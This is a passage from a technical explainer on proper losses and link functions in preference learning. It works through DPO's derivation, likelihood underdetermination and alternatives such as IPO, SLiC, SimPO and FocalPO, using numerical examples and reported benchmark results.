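Even a small change to the link can matter. For φ(v) = (1 − v)², the formula gives the probability (1 + v)/2, so scores above 1 or below −1 don't correspond to any probability. One proposed fix is to round them to 1 or 0. Mey and Loog test this with a straight-line model on three equally common inputs, x = −1, 0 and 3, with true probabilities 0, 1/3 and 1. After rounding, the line v = 2x − 1/3 gives all three correctly. (They print the constant as −1/4, which would make the middle probability 0.375.) Training does not produce this line, because its score of 5.67 at x = 3 has a penalty of almost 22 even though the event is certain. It produces a flatter line, which gives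 probabilities of 0.04, 0.28 and 1. Squared hinge loss, which has no penalty for signed scores beyond 1, matches the rounded link and recovers the correct probabilities.

Papers on preferences also use "link" for the function that connects rewards to human choices, which is the sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry model. Logistic loss uses the inverse of the sigmoid, the log-odds, as its link, so the score equals the reward difference. If people's choices follow some other curve, the loss can still recover the preference probability, but the score no longer measures the reward difference. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that direct preference optimization performed worse in an artificial experiment with known rewards as the actual choice curve moved away from the assumed one.

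### How strongly a mistake moves the score

Training changes the score, so its speed depends on the slope of the loss with respect to v. We already have the slope with respect to p, which is (p − η)w(p). By the chain rule, we multiply it by the rate at which p changes with v, which is 1/ψ′(p):

∂L/∂v = (p − η) · w(p)/ψ′(p), where p = ψ⁻¹(v).

The gradient is the error in the probability times a factor that depends on the loss and the link. For a single record, the outcome y replaces η.

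With the log-odds link, 1/ψ′(p) = p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The weight of log loss is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the two cancel and the gradient is p − y. The weight of squared loss is 2, so nothing cancels and the gradient is 2p(1 − p)(p − y). The difference is largest for confident mistakes. The following gradients are for an event that happened:

| Predicted probability | Log loss | Squared loss |
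| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.16 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.02 |
| 0.001 | −1.00 | −0.002 |

Log loss and squared loss are both strictly proper and have the same minimiser. But at a prediction of 0.01, the correction under squared loss is about fifty times weaker, and it weakens further as the prediction gets worse. Suppose the event is certain and each training step moves the score by 0.1 times the gradient. Starting from a prediction of 0.01, log loss reaches one half in about 56 steps, while squared loss needs nearly 580. After a hundred steps, training with squared loss would have barely corrected the prediction, even though the loss is minimised at the correct probability.

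A weak correction is sometimes useful. If an annotator clicked the wrong response by accident, log loss pushes the model strongly towards the error, while squared loss barely moves it. Exponential loss pushes harder than either. At a prediction of 0.01, its gradient with respect to its own score is about −10.

### Canonical links and convexity

The cancellation under log loss is the result of a suitable choice of link. Buja and colleagues define the *canonical link* of a loss by ψ′(p) = w(p), which makes the extra factor equal to 1 and the gradient simply p − η. Any strictly proper loss with a smooth weight function has one. *DPO Unchained* (2025) gives it in a convenient form, as the difference between the two penalties:

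ψ(p) = ℓ₀(p) − ℓ₁(p).

For log loss, the canonical link is −ln(1 − p) + ln p, the log-odds. Direct preference optimization pairs log loss with this link. For squared loss, the canonical link is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, which keeps the gradient proportional to the error but gives no probability for scores outside −1 to 1. The log-odds link, which Buja and colleagues recommend as more meaningful, covers every score, but with squared loss it weakens the gradient for confident mistakes.

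Exponential loss combines boosting loss with a link that is not canonical. This link has slope 1/(2p(1 − p)), while the canonical link's slope would be proportional to the weight of boosting loss, and therefore to (p(1 − p))^(−3/2).

The link also determines whether the loss is *convex* in the score, which means that its slope never decreases as the score rises. Reid and Williamson prove that a strictly proper composite loss with smooth w and ψ is convex for both outcomes exactly when

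−1/p ≤ w′(p)/w(p) − ψ″(p)/ψ′(p) ≤ 1/(1 − p)

for every p between 0 and 1. With a canonical link the middle expression is zero, so the condition always holds. Exponential loss meets it too, although its link is not canonical. Squared loss with the log-odds link satisfies the condition only for p between 1/3 and 2/3. Below 1/3 the pull towards an event that happened gets weaker as the prediction gets worse, which is the pattern in the table.

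Even when the expected loss for a single prediction is not convex in the score, it has no false local minimum, because an increasing link changes the size of the slope but not its sign. Reid and Williamson call such a loss *quasi-convex* in the score. The curve may still be almost flat far from its minimum.

Adding up the losses from several predictions can create a local minimum that is not the global one, because a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. Suppose a model has one adjustable number θ and gives two pairs of responses the scores θ + 6 and θ − 6. Both pairs have a preference probability of 0.7, so no value of θ is right for both. Under squared loss with a sigmoid, the total regret has a minimum of 0.49 near θ = −5.2 and another of 0.09 near θ = 6.8. Training that starts at θ = −8 would stop at the worse minimum. Log loss with a sigmoid has a single minimum, near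 θ = 5.6, because it is convex in the score and a sum of convex functions is convex.

That advantage is guaranteed only when the score is a linear function of the model's parameters. A neural network's score is not, so a loss that is convex in the score can still have local minima in the parameters that are not global. Convexity therefore matters less for language models than for logistic regression, and *DPO Unchained* argues that preference losses can do without it.

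### Classification calibration

A trainer who only needs the model to pick the more likely outcome can accept a weaker guarantee than strict properness. A loss is *classification-calibrated* if its minimiser always falls on the same side of one half as the true probability. Absolute loss is improper because it exaggerates probabilities, but it is classification-calibrated because it never moves them across one half. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that focal loss is also classification-calibrated. Training with a classification-calibrated loss does not guarantee that the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies of events.

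When φ is a convex function of the signed score, a negative φ′(0) is enough to ensure that the expected loss is minimized at a positive score whenever η is above one half. This is because the slope of the expected loss at v = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is then negative. This test uses the derivative at only one point, so it cannot establish whether the other scores correspond to the right probabilities.

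Reid and Williamson extend calibration from a threshold of one half to any threshold c. A loss is calibrated at c if, for every true probability other than c, the expected loss of predictions at c or on the wrong side of it stays strictly above the minimum. They prove that a loss is calibrated at every threshold between 0 and 1 exactly when it is strictly proper.

If a loss is calibrated at every threshold, any prediction p that differs from η has a higher expected loss than the minimum, because some threshold lies between them and p is on the wrong side of it. Only η can therefore minimize the expected loss. Conversely, suppose that the loss is strictly proper and that η is below a threshold c. The regret never decreases as the prediction moves away from η, so every prediction at or above c has at least the regret of predicting c, which is positive. The same argument works when η is above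 c.

The result matters whenever someone acts on a threshold other than one half. A developer might send a pair of responses to a second annotator if the model's preference probability is between 0.35 and 0.65. For the blue-sky pair, a model trained with focal loss would output 0.58 instead of 0.7 at its best score, so the developer would pay for an unnecessary second opinion. Accuracy tests would not reveal the problem, since the predicted winner is the same at either probability. In the artificial experiment by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, networks trained with log loss and focal loss made roughly the same number of classification errors, but only the log-loss network gave the right probabilities without a correction.

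## How direct preference optimization uses a proper loss

The usual way to train a policy on preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. The first fits a reward network to the preferences. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates responses, the network scores them, and the trainer adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces both stages with a log loss on probabilities that come from the policy itself.

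### From a penalised reward to a log loss

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the aim of the second stage. Fix one prompt, and write π(y) for the probability that the policy writes response y and π_ref(y) for the reference policy's probability. The trainer wants to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward of y and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Both averages run over responses that the policy π writes.

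This problem has an exact solution. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

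Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum includes every text the model could write. That is why the two-stage method needs reinforcement learning. DPO uses the rearranged formula instead. Its first term, β times the log ratio, is the *implicit reward* of a response. The second term, β ln Z, is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's:

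r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β ln(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β ln(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).

The right-hand side is the *reward gap*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference probability η is the sigmoid of the reward difference, and therefore the sigmoid of the optimal policy's reward gap. The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training and applies log loss to each recorded choice:

loss = −ln σ(reward gap of the winner over the loser).

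Everything in this loss is easy to compute. The trainer runs both responses through the two models and adds up log probabilities.

Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every reward gap is 0, every predicted preference probability is one half and the loss is 0.693. As with any logistic loss, the gradient weights each pair by the error in its predicted probability, so pairs that the policy already predicts well have little influence. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model's text degenerated.

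"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" also proves that writing rewards as log ratios does not rule out any optimal policy. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy, and each set of such rewards includes one that is β times a log ratio.

In the original experiments, DPO often did better than the two-stage method. One task was to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. DPO got more reward than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO had access to the classifier. The two methods have the same optimum, so the difference must come from how close each gets to it.

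### Log loss in the penalty

*DPO Unchained* points out that log loss appears twice in DPO. It is the training loss, and it also underlies the penalty, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the regret of log loss. Suppose a forecaster used the reference policy, π_ref, to predict which response the trained policy, π, will write. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the extra log loss that this forecaster would incur, on average, compared with one who knew π.

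The two uses concern different outcomes: a whole response, one of a vast number, in the penalty, and an annotator's choice between two responses in the training loss. The penalty determines the formula for the implicit reward, so a different penalty would replace the log ratio with something else. The training loss determines how DPO fits the resulting preference probabilities. Another strictly proper loss could replace it without moving the minimum, provided that some policy matches all the probabilities.

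### Pair probabilities and whole policies

Because the loss is strictly proper, its expected value for a compared pair is lowest only when the sigmoid of the reward gap equals η. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy can be any distribution, a single policy achieves this for every pair.

If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold, there may be no policy that matches the true preference probabilities. In the earlier example, those probabilities were 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, the expected loss is lowest when the policy predicts 0.60 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.70 for A over C. All three predictions are wrong, and the highest is for A over C, which is the weakest of the true preferences.

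*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) studies the minimiser without assuming Bradley-Terry, and concludes that DPO and RLHF may reach very different policies depending on the preference data. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that the two methods have the same optimal policy if some reward function minimises the reward-model loss. A reward network trained on the three pairs above would therefore make the same compromise as DPO. Any difference between the methods must come from different training pairs, the optimisation or the limits of the models. On the last of these, *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) notes that the closed-form optimum assumes a fully flexible policy, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) derives the equivalence for policies that store a separate probability for every response.

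Even when the fit is perfect, the right probability for each pair may not determine the policy. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let β be 1, and suppose that annotators choose A over B with probability 0.8 and never see C. The odds of 0.8 are 4 to 1, so the lowest expected loss requires

π(A)/π(B) = (0.5/0.3) × 4 = 6.67.

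The loss depends on nothing else, so C can have any share. Every policy below has the ratio 6.67, except the reference policy in the first row.

| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Predicted probability of A over B | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.500 |

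In the last row, the policy nearly always writes a response that no annotator has read, and no policy can have a lower loss.

Comparing B with C as well removes the freedom. Suppose annotators choose each half the time. The reward gap between B and C must then be 0, so they keep their reference ratio of 1.5. The probabilities of A, B and C are in the proportions 20 to 3 to 2, which gives 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. The closed form gives the same policy for a reward of 1.39 for A and 0 for B and C.

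In general, the comparisons for a prompt must link all its responses, directly or through other responses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) need such a condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* to get from pairs to a full policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the optimum is unique when the trainer samples every response with positive probability. Real datasets don't come close to covering all the responses. Hu and colleagues observe that some public datasets have two responses and one label per prompt, while the number of possible responses is vast.

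The two-stage method is missing the same data, since choices between A and B provide no information about C's reward. But the reward network still gives C some score, good or bad, and whenever the policy generates C, reinforcement learning uses that score to update it. DPO never evaluates responses outside the dataset.

### When both responses lose probability

A policy in training can therefore reduce its loss while the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one constraint on two unknown probabilities. In its example, the reference policy gives the winner 0.02 and the loser 0.01, β is 1 and the target preference probability is 10/11, so the trained policy must make the winner 20 times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this and make both responses more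 likely than before, but 0.001 and 0.00005 also satisfy it and make both less likely. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.0002, which would make the ratio 5.)

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the second case in a small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained with DPO. The log probability of the preferred responses rose slowly at first and then fell, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout.

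One explanation for why training can lower the winner's probability is that the two responses share parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log probabilities with respect to those parameters. A small training step changes the winner's log probability in proportion to |g_w|² − g_w·g_l, and the loser's in proportion to g_w·g_l − |g_l|². The first expression exceeds the second by |g_w − g_l|², so the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's rises whenever the gradients differ. But both probabilities can still fall. For example, if the responses have similar wording, their gradients may point in the same direction. If the loser's gradient is also 1.5 times as long, then in units of |g_w|², the winner's log probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the loser's by 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75.

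Probability removed from some responses must move to others, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that it shifts to responses unlike those in the training data. Jian and colleagues tested a simple case by asking their model for 11 × 12. From 500 sampled responses, they chose five correct ones as winners and five incorrect ones as losers, leaving out the model's most likely output. Training made the winners more likely and the losers less likely, as intended, but it also made the output they had left out more likely, even though it had no label.

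A decline in a response's probability can be correct. In the three-response example with both comparisons, B falls from 0.3 to 0.12 and C from 0.2 to 0.08, because A is better than either. A decline is a problem when the lost probability goes to responses nobody has judged.

Asadi and colleagues propose repairing DPO with a constraint that keeps a chosen function of the two probabilities, such as the sum of their logarithms, at its reference value. The winner's probability must then rise and the loser's must fall. Their method beat DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. But the constraint also rules out correct declines in both probabilities, such as those of B and C under the penalised objective.

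Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the problem *likelihood underdetermination* and trace it to a term hidden in the DPO loss. Let d be the reward gap for a pair. Since ln σ(d) − ln σ(−d) = d, the expected log loss can be rewritten as

−(η − ½)d + KL(½ ‖ σ(d)) + ln 2,

where the divergence is between an even coin and a coin with probability σ(d). At η = 0.8 and d = 1.39, the three terms are −0.416, 0.223 and 0.693, which add up to the 0.500 in the table.

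Only the first term depends on what people prefer. Averaged over all pairs, it gives each response a score and favors raising the log probability of responses with positive scores. The score is the fraction of the time annotators choose that response over the others, minus one half. The second term pulls every reward gap towards 0, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy. If this term covered all pairs of responses, it would be zero only when the two policies were identical, but DPO computes it only for pairs in the dataset, so it does not constrain the other responses.

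Guo and colleagues restore the missing part. Summing over all pairs of responses is impossible, so they group every unlabelled response into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled ones. The penalty then covers comparisons with this group, with almost no extra computation. They prove that if an optimum exists, the group's probability there is a fixed multiple of its reference value. Responses with positive scores have a larger multiple than the group, and those with negative scores have a smaller one.

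For preference pairs, one version of their method is equivalent to DPO with added comparisons between a labelled response and the hyper response, labelled as if annotators had tossed a coin. In the example where C is unlabelled, giving the three comparisons equal weight puts the optimum at about 0.66 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.17 for C. This determines C's share, but no Bradley-Terry model fits both the invented labels and the real one, and the predicted probability of A over B drops from 0.8 to 0.70. Giving the invented comparisons less weight reduces this error. As their weight approaches zero, the policy approaches 0.74, 0.11 and 0.15, which has the correct ratio of 6.67 between A and B and still determines C's share. These values differ from the 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 obtained with a real comparison of B and C, because the invented ties contain no information about how annotators would judge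 C.

The method worked well in their tests. They first trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. With β at 0.1, DPO's responses became much longer during training and its win rate declined substantially, while the new method's response length and win rate stayed steady. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the UltraFeedback dataset and reported each method's best result over several values of β.

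| Test | DPO | Guo and colleagues' method for pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate (%) | 19.80 | 19.56 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | 18.36 | 20.21 |
| MT-Bench, score | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 19.22 | 29.02 |
| ARC, science questions | 61.77 | 61.26 |

The gains are large for instruction following and small or absent elsewhere. This suggests that underdetermination is a real problem for DPO but tuning β controls part of it.

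### Fitting a pair while favouring the loser

Suppose the reference policy generates the loser ten times as often as the winner. With β = 1 and a preference probability of 0.8, training again multiplies the winner's odds by 4, raising them from 0.1 to 0.4. The trained policy then implies the correct preference probability but still generates the loser two and a half times as often as the winner.

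Yang and colleagues regard this as a flaw in DPO's derivation, which they say assumes that the optimal RLHF policy favours whichever response people prefer. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives only if the policy does so for every pair in the dataset.

But the penalised objective is highest at odds of 0.4. The following table shows the objective as the winner's share of the probability grows, assuming that these are the only two responses and that the reward is 1.39 for the winner and 0 for the loser.

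| Winner's share | Expected reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09 (reference) | 0.126 | 0 | 0.126 |
| 0.29 (odds of 0.4) | 0.396 | 0.155 | 0.241 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.553 | 0.140 |
| 0.80 | 1.109 | 1.437 | −0.328 |

Moving to even odds would earn more reward, but the added penalty would exceed the added reward. A trainer who chooses β = 1 accepts that a moderate preference does not justify such a large departure from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning with the correct reward would also lead to 0.4.

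Yang and colleagues concede most of this. They write that RLHF's optimal trade-off can also be a policy that favours the loser, and that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whichever response the policy favours. They still argue that DPO's loss on a recorded winner keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so DPO has no finite optimum, while RLHF does. That is true when a pair has only one label, whether or not the reference policy already favours the winner. If the data contain both choices in the proportions 80 to 20, DPO's expected loss is lowest at odds of exactly 0.4. Whether the two methods agree therefore doesn't depend on which response the optimal policy favours.

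The objection is more convincing as a warning against taking a low loss to mean that the model now prefers good responses. In this example, the loss on a recorded win has already fallen to 0.095 by the time the two responses are equally likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO rarely reverses the order in which the reference policy ranks two responses, and that even perfect optimisation would leave some pairs in the wrong order.

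How often this happens depends on the scale of the rewards. Yang and colleagues estimate that the optimal policy favours the loser in 45.5% of pairs, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The reference policy's log odds vary widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 46.69, probably in large part because longer responses have much lower probabilities. The average correction from the reward is only 0.20. At β = 0.1, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, so under Bradley-Terry people would choose the winner just 50.5% of the time. If they chose it 80% of the time, the correction would be 13.9, and the optimal policy would favour the loser in closer to a third of pairs, assuming the log odds are roughly normally distributed. That share is still large, but it arises because the reference policy often gives the two responses very different probabilities, which would affect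 reinforcement learning too.

Yang and colleagues propose adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for giving recorded winners higher log odds, regardless of which text the reference policy makes more likely. The resulting loss is −ln σ(reward gap − margin), where the margin is a constant times 1/π_ref(winner) + 1/π_ref(loser). The margin would be astronomically large for texts of ordinary length, so the experiments presumably use a rescaled version. With a margin, the reward gap no longer equals the log odds of the preference probability. A second version requires a minimum log odds for each winner, but they have not yet tested it.

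With the ordinary reference policy, the first version improved on DPO only slightly on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-adjusted win rate of 26.57% against DPO's 25.09%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, it won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. Deliberately spoiling the reference policy by training it on rejected responses made the difference much larger. With 20% of the data used in this way, the new method scored 27.60% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 17.23%. A margin therefore seems most useful when the reference policy is poor.

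Lowering β is a simpler way to favour the winner. At β = 0.5, the example's odds are multiplied by 16 instead of 4, and rise from 0.1 to 1.6. But the same β applies to every pair. If the reference policy already writes the winner of another pair four times as often as its loser, which matches a preference probability of 0.8, DPO raises that ratio to 16 at β = 1 and to 64 at β = 0.5. Hu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a broad family of losses that includes DPO's. Their ideal is a policy whose proportions follow people's preferences. Under mild assumptions, if minimising one of these losses brings the policy closer to the ideal on prompts where the reference policy was poor, it also moves the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference policy had already reached it.

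## Which pairwise losses recover the preference probability

DPO applies log loss to the reward gap, but other losses can be used instead. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that several rival methods differ from DPO mainly in their choice of loss, and that other losses for binary classification would yield further methods. It requires a loss φ that is convex in the gap and decreasing at zero. By the earlier test for classification calibration, such a loss gives the more popular response a positive gap. These conditions don't settle whether we can recover the preference probability from the size of the gap, for example whether 70% or 90% of annotators chose the short explanation of the blue sky.

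Suppose the first response wins a fraction η of the recorded choices, and its score exceeds the second's by d. If d can vary freely, training moves it to the value that minimizes the expected loss. If this value is different for each η, a trainer can use the link formula to recover η from d.

| Objective | Loss on a recorded win | Best gap, η = 0.7 | Best gap, η = 0.9 | η from the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
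| Logistic (DPO) | ln(1 + e^(−d)) | 0.85 | 2.20 | σ(d) |
| Exponential | e^(−d) | 0.42 | 1.10 | σ(2d) |
| Squared gap (IPO), τ = 0.1 | (h − 1/(2τ))² | 2 | 4 | ½ + τh |
| Hinge (SLiC), width 1 | max(0, 1 − d) | 1 | 1 | impossible |
| Logistic with target margin (SimPO), γ = 1 | ln(1 + e^(γ−d)) | 1.43 | 3.10 | σ(γ + d) / (σ(γ + d) + σ(γ − d)) |

The rows use different units, so the gaps in the two columns can be compared only within a row. IPO's h is the difference between the two log ratios before multiplication by β, and SimPO's d doesn't involve the reference policy.

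The logistic and exponential rows follow from earlier results, because the best score is the log-odds under logistic loss and half the log-odds under exponential loss. Tang and colleagues also list the "Savage loss", 1/(1 + e^d)². This equals (1 − σ(d))², the squared loss with a sigmoid, so it has the same best gaps as DPO.

### IPO: squared loss on the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed *identity preference optimization* (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They point out that under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO in effect maximises the average log-odds of winning, minus the penalty. Log-odds change faster near certainty, so raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.9933 adds as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. They doubt that a trainer should value the two equally. IPO instead maximises the plain probability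 that the policy's response beats one drawn from the distribution that supplied the data, minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy. τ plays the same role as β.

This aim leads to the loss in the table. Write c for 1/(2τ). The expected loss is

η(h − c)² + (1 − η)(h + c)²,

with derivative 2(h − (2η − 1)c), so the best gap is

h = (2η − 1)/(2τ).

With τ = 0.1, c is 5 and the best gaps are 0.4 × 5 = 2 and 0.8 × 5 = 4. The gap is linear in η, so each percentage point increase in η adds 0.1 to it. Under logistic loss, raising η from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the gap, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70.

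Solving for η gives η = ½ + τh. If we call this value p, the penalty for a recorded win becomes (1 − p)²/τ². IPO is therefore the squared loss from the rain example with a linear link, and it recovers the preference probability exactly.

As with the squared loss in the section on links, some scores match no probability. Here these are gaps above 1/(2τ) or below −1/(2τ), which are 5 and −5 when τ = 0.1. A network with shared parameters can still produce such gaps, and the loss for a recorded winner rises again once its gap exceeds 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, a winner with a gap of 15 has a loss of 100, the same as one with a gap of −5, which corresponds to certainty that it would lose. The truncated quadratic loss in Tang and colleagues' list is the squared hinge loss from the section on links, and it avoids this penalty.

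*Cal-DPO* (2024) mentions not requiring the Bradley-Terry model as a potential advantage of IPO. IPO's aim does make sense for any set of preferences, but recovering the probability for each pair still requires the preferences to be consistent, though in a different way than under Bradley-Terry. A policy has one log ratio per response, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) turn this into a test in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. The test takes the best gap for each pair in isolation and adds up the gaps around every triangle of responses, from A to B to C and back to A. A single score per response can match all the pairs only if every sum is zero.

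Logistic loss passes the test exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. For IPO, the amounts by which the preference probabilities exceed one half must add up. If annotators choose A over B and B over C with probability 0.7 each, the probability of choosing A over C must be 0.9 for IPO to fit all three, and 0.84 for DPO. If the first two probabilities were 0.9, the third would have to be 1.3 for IPO, which is impossible. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.84, and the dataset contains the three pairs equally often. DPO then recovers all three, while IPO's best policy gives 0.68, 0.68 and 0.86. Tang and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, IPO preserves each response's average probability of beating a response from the data. In this example, A's average over B and C is 0.77 under both the true probabilities and IPO's fit.

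### The hinge keeps only the order

*Sequence likelihood calibration* (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the winner leads by a chosen width and grows in a straight line below that. With a width of 1 and a gap between −1 and 1, the expected loss is

η(1 − d) + (1 − η)(1 + d) = 1 − (2η − 1)d.

If η is above one half, the expected loss falls steadily as d increases to 1. Past d = 1, recorded wins have no penalty, so the expected loss becomes (1 − η)(1 + d), which rises with d. The minimum is therefore at d = 1 whether the preference probability is 0.51, 0.7 or 0.9. A different width would move the minimum equally for all three. If η is exactly one half, every gap from −1 to 1 minimizes the expected loss.

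The original method, *SLiC-HF* (2023), applies the hinge to the responses' log probabilities, not to their ratios with a reference policy, and adds a cross-entropy loss on target texts to keep the model near its starting point. If the cross-entropy loss is strong enough, it can hold the gap below the hinge's width, and the gap then varies with η. But the gap also depends on the target texts and the weight of the cross-entropy loss, so a given gap doesn't correspond to a fixed probability.

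### A target margin changes the link

*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference policy. It scores a response as β times the average log probability per token. Its loss subtracts a target margin γ from the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, then applies the sigmoid and the logarithm. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives 0.5 to 1.4 as the usual range for γ.

It would be natural to expect the margin to shift every gap by γ, from 0.85 to 1.85 in the blue-sky example. That would happen if the margin always counted against the same response. It counts against whichever response won, so the two label orders pull in opposite directions. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

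ησ(γ − d) = (1 − η)σ(γ + d).

For η = 0.7 and γ = 1, the solution is d = 1.43, where both sides of the equation equal 0.276. The ordinary sigmoid of this gap is 0.81, and the sigmoid of the best gap for η = 0.9 is 0.96.

Subtracting the margin before applying the sigmoid doesn't give the right probability either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes SimPO's preference model as σ(d − γ), which gives 0.61 for the first response and 0.08 for the second. These add up to only 0.69. (One can read the missing 0.31 as the chance that an annotator declines to choose.) The conversion in the last column of the table gives the correct 0.7. It rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the gap grows, so each preference probability corresponds to exactly one gap, and the loss is still strictly proper composite, with a link that depends on γ. Dividing all the gaps by one constant would not correct the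 sigmoid, because the margin multiplies the log-odds by 1.69 at η = 0.7 but by 1.41 at η = 0.9.

Recovering η from SimPO also gives less information about the policy than recovering it from DPO. If β is 10, a value that *SimPO* found better in some settings, a gap of 1.43 means that the short explanation's tokens have an average log probability 0.143 higher. The policy is then about 1.6 million times as likely to write the preferred response if both responses have 100 tokens, but only about 4 times as likely if both have 10.

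### FocalPO and its second valley

The focal loss from the section on links gives less weight to examples that the model already predicts well. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead give less weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, arguing that DPO produces its largest gradients on these pairs but rarely corrects them. Their loss on a recorded win is −pᵏ ln p, where p = σ(d) and k = 0.05.

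With such a small exponent, the loss looks almost like DPO's. At η = 0.7 the expected loss has a minimum at a gap of 0.94, which a sigmoid turns into 0.72. At η = 0.9 the minimum is at 2.45, or 0.92. These are slight exaggerations, and the link formula would correct them. Much larger gaps behave differently, as the expected loss at η = 0.7 shows:

| Gap | −100 | 0 | 0.94 | 20 | 72 | 100 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
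| Expected loss | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 2.21 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.003 |

As p approaches zero, the factor pᵏ shrinks faster than −ln p grows, so extreme mistakes receive almost no penalty. A gap of −100, which amounts to certainty that the less popular response wins, has a lower expected loss than the sensible gap of 0.94. The loss is therefore improper, and no link can make it proper, because the expected loss is lowest at infinite gaps for every η. If a recorded winner's gap falls below −20, gradient descent lowers it further.

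The flaw comes from an approximation. Liu and colleagues first write the weighting factor as (1 − p)^(−k). With that factor, the expected loss grows without limit as the gap moves far enough in either direction, so its minimum is at a finite gap. They replaced the factor with pᵏ to simplify the optimisation, and mention that the original often made the gradients numerically undefined. In practice, the second valley is probably too far away to matter. Training starts at a gap of 0, on the near side of the hill, and at β = 0.01, which they used for one model, a gap of 20 would require the two log ratios to differ by 2,000.

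### Pairs with a single label

The best reward gaps in the table are calculated assuming that the two label orders occur in proportion to their true probabilities. When a pair has only one label, the recorded winner's observed frequency is 1 whatever the true probability. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that the Bradley-Terry model then requires an infinite reward gap.

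Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made this their main objection to DPO. Even if people prefer a response only 80% of the time, a handful of labels may all favor it. DPO's optimal policy then gives the other response zero probability. Raising β doesn't help, because an infinite reward gap requires an infinite log ratio at any β. The penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference policy therefore doesn't change the optimum.

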